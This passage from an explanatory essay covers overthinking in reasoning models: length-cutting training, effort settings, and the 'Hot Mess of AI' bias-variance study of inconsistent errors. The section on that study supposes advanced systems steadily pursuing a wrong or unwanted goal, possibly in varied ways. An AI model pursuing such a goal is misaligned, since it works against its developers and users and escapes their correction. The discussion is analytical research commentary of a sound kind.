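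The stronger Qwen3-8B gained little accuracy. One version of the SAGE training halved the length of its answers on the 2025 contest, from 18,342 tokens to 9,183, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.0%. On MATH-500, its answers were also about half as long, and its score did not change. This is good evidence that training can remove wasted thought. If the removed reasoning had been making answers worse, accuracy would have risen, so the results only weakly support that explanation. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and the main tests were all in mathematics, so the results may differ for larger models and other subjects.

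A simpler rule, which needs no training, is to make several attempts and keep the shortest. Huang and colleagues cite Michael Hassid's group, which found that on two mathematics contests QwQ-32B's shortest attempt was right 2 percentage points more often than a random attempt and used 31% fewer tokens. The rule works whether long reasoning causes mistakes or results from them, because it relies only on the correlation between the two. But the discarded attempts also use compute.

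### Leaving the choice to users

Companies that sell reasoning models also let users make part of the decision through effort settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits*, OpenAI employee Vaibhav Srivastav advised users to start at a low level and raise it only when necessary. He recommended the lowest levels for quick, clear tasks, and "high" and "xhigh" for complex work or careful checking. He also warned that the levels don't match those of GPT-5.5, so people switching from that model should start one level lower than they are used to.

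Starting at low effort works well for a user who can check the result. Suppose a low-effort attempt costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time, while a high-effort attempt costs $4 and succeeds 80% of the time. A user who tries low effort first and repeats only the failures at high effort pays $2.60 on average, and succeeds at least as often as one who always uses high effort. A user who can't recognise a failure doesn't know when to raise the effort. The Decoder comments that even ambitious users will struggle to choose the right level without running their own tests.

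The user knows how valuable a right answer is and how long they can wait, while the model may be better able to estimate how hard the question is. An effort setting could use both kinds of information if it set a penalty for each token and let the model choose how much to reason. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling this way but got poor results at low effort.

### Whether capability removes the problem

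Guan and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether overthinking fades as models improve, as it should if it were only a sign of a weak model. Among three related DeepSeek models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the average fall from the peak shrank from 13.4 points to 9.5 and then 8.9, but the share of tokens after the peak stayed at about two-thirds. Of two Qwen3 models, the larger had a smaller fall (5.6 points against 9.1) but a slightly greater share of tokens after the peak (74% against 71%).

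Larger models therefore seem to lose fewer correct answers by thinking longer, but they do just as much unnecessary thinking. Part of their smaller drop in accuracy could come from how it was measured. Repeated answers vary most when a model is right about half the time, so the false peaks in accuracy will tend to be higher for a weak model than for one that is nearly always right.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models also make more consistent errors. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They divided a model's error into bias² and variance, as in Gigerenzer's argument for simple rules, but here variance is how much the model's answers differ when it attempts the same question again. Their measure of inconsistency is the share of the error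 that comes from variance:

variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

For example, one model always gets the same half of the questions right and gives the same wrong answers to the rest. Another gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer to each question, with equal probability. Both score 50%. If we measure squared error, the first model's inconsistency is 0% and the second's is 50%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, with at least 30 attempts at each question. Errors were less consistent on questions that drew longer reasoning. This could be because those questions were harder, so they also split each model's attempts at each question into shorter and longer halves. The longer attempts were substantially less consistent, although accuracy barely differed.

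As with Gema's logic puzzles, this doesn't show that length was the cause, because a model that is unsure of an answer may both write more and give more varied answers. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget themselves, accuracy on the science questions improved, and inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that larger budgets give models more chances to correct mistakes, but the companies don't publish how the budgets work. Ghosal's group did find that answers became more varied when it forced models to continue, but it pushed them far beyond their usual length.

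Averaging several attempts reduced inconsistency much more reliably. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 of o4-mini's attempts at each science question, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts while bias stayed the same. This helps explain why Ghosal's many short attempts did better than one long trace. But averaging is impractical for many agents, since an agent can't try again after it has sent an email or deleted a file.

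Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions from a test of general knowledge. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest, inconsistency stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest questions.

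A larger model can score higher on this measure and still be less erratic. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 20 and 30. The larger model makes half as much error, and its answers vary less from one attempt to the next, but its inconsistency is 60%, compared with 40% for the smaller model, because bias² fell proportionally more than variance.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. The experiments offer limited support for this, because they compare answers with a known target and don't identify what goal, if any, produced the answers. A system with a fixed but unwanted goal could pursue it in a different way on each attempt, and its errors would count as inconsistent. They also acknowledge that if developers train a model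 towards the wrong objective, consistent errors could dominate as the model becomes more capable.

To avoid replacing a right answer with a wrong one, a model needs to judge its own answers. As its reasoning improves, it needs this judgment less often, but the judgment must be more accurate to help. Suppose a model's early and final answers differ on 20 questions, and exactly one of the two is right each time. If the final answer is right on 12 of them, the model must pick the right answer more than 60% of the time to do better than always keeping the final one. If better reasoning makes the final answer right on 15 of the 20, only 5 right answers are lost by always keeping the final one, instead of 8, but the model must now pick correctly more than 75% of the time to improve on that.
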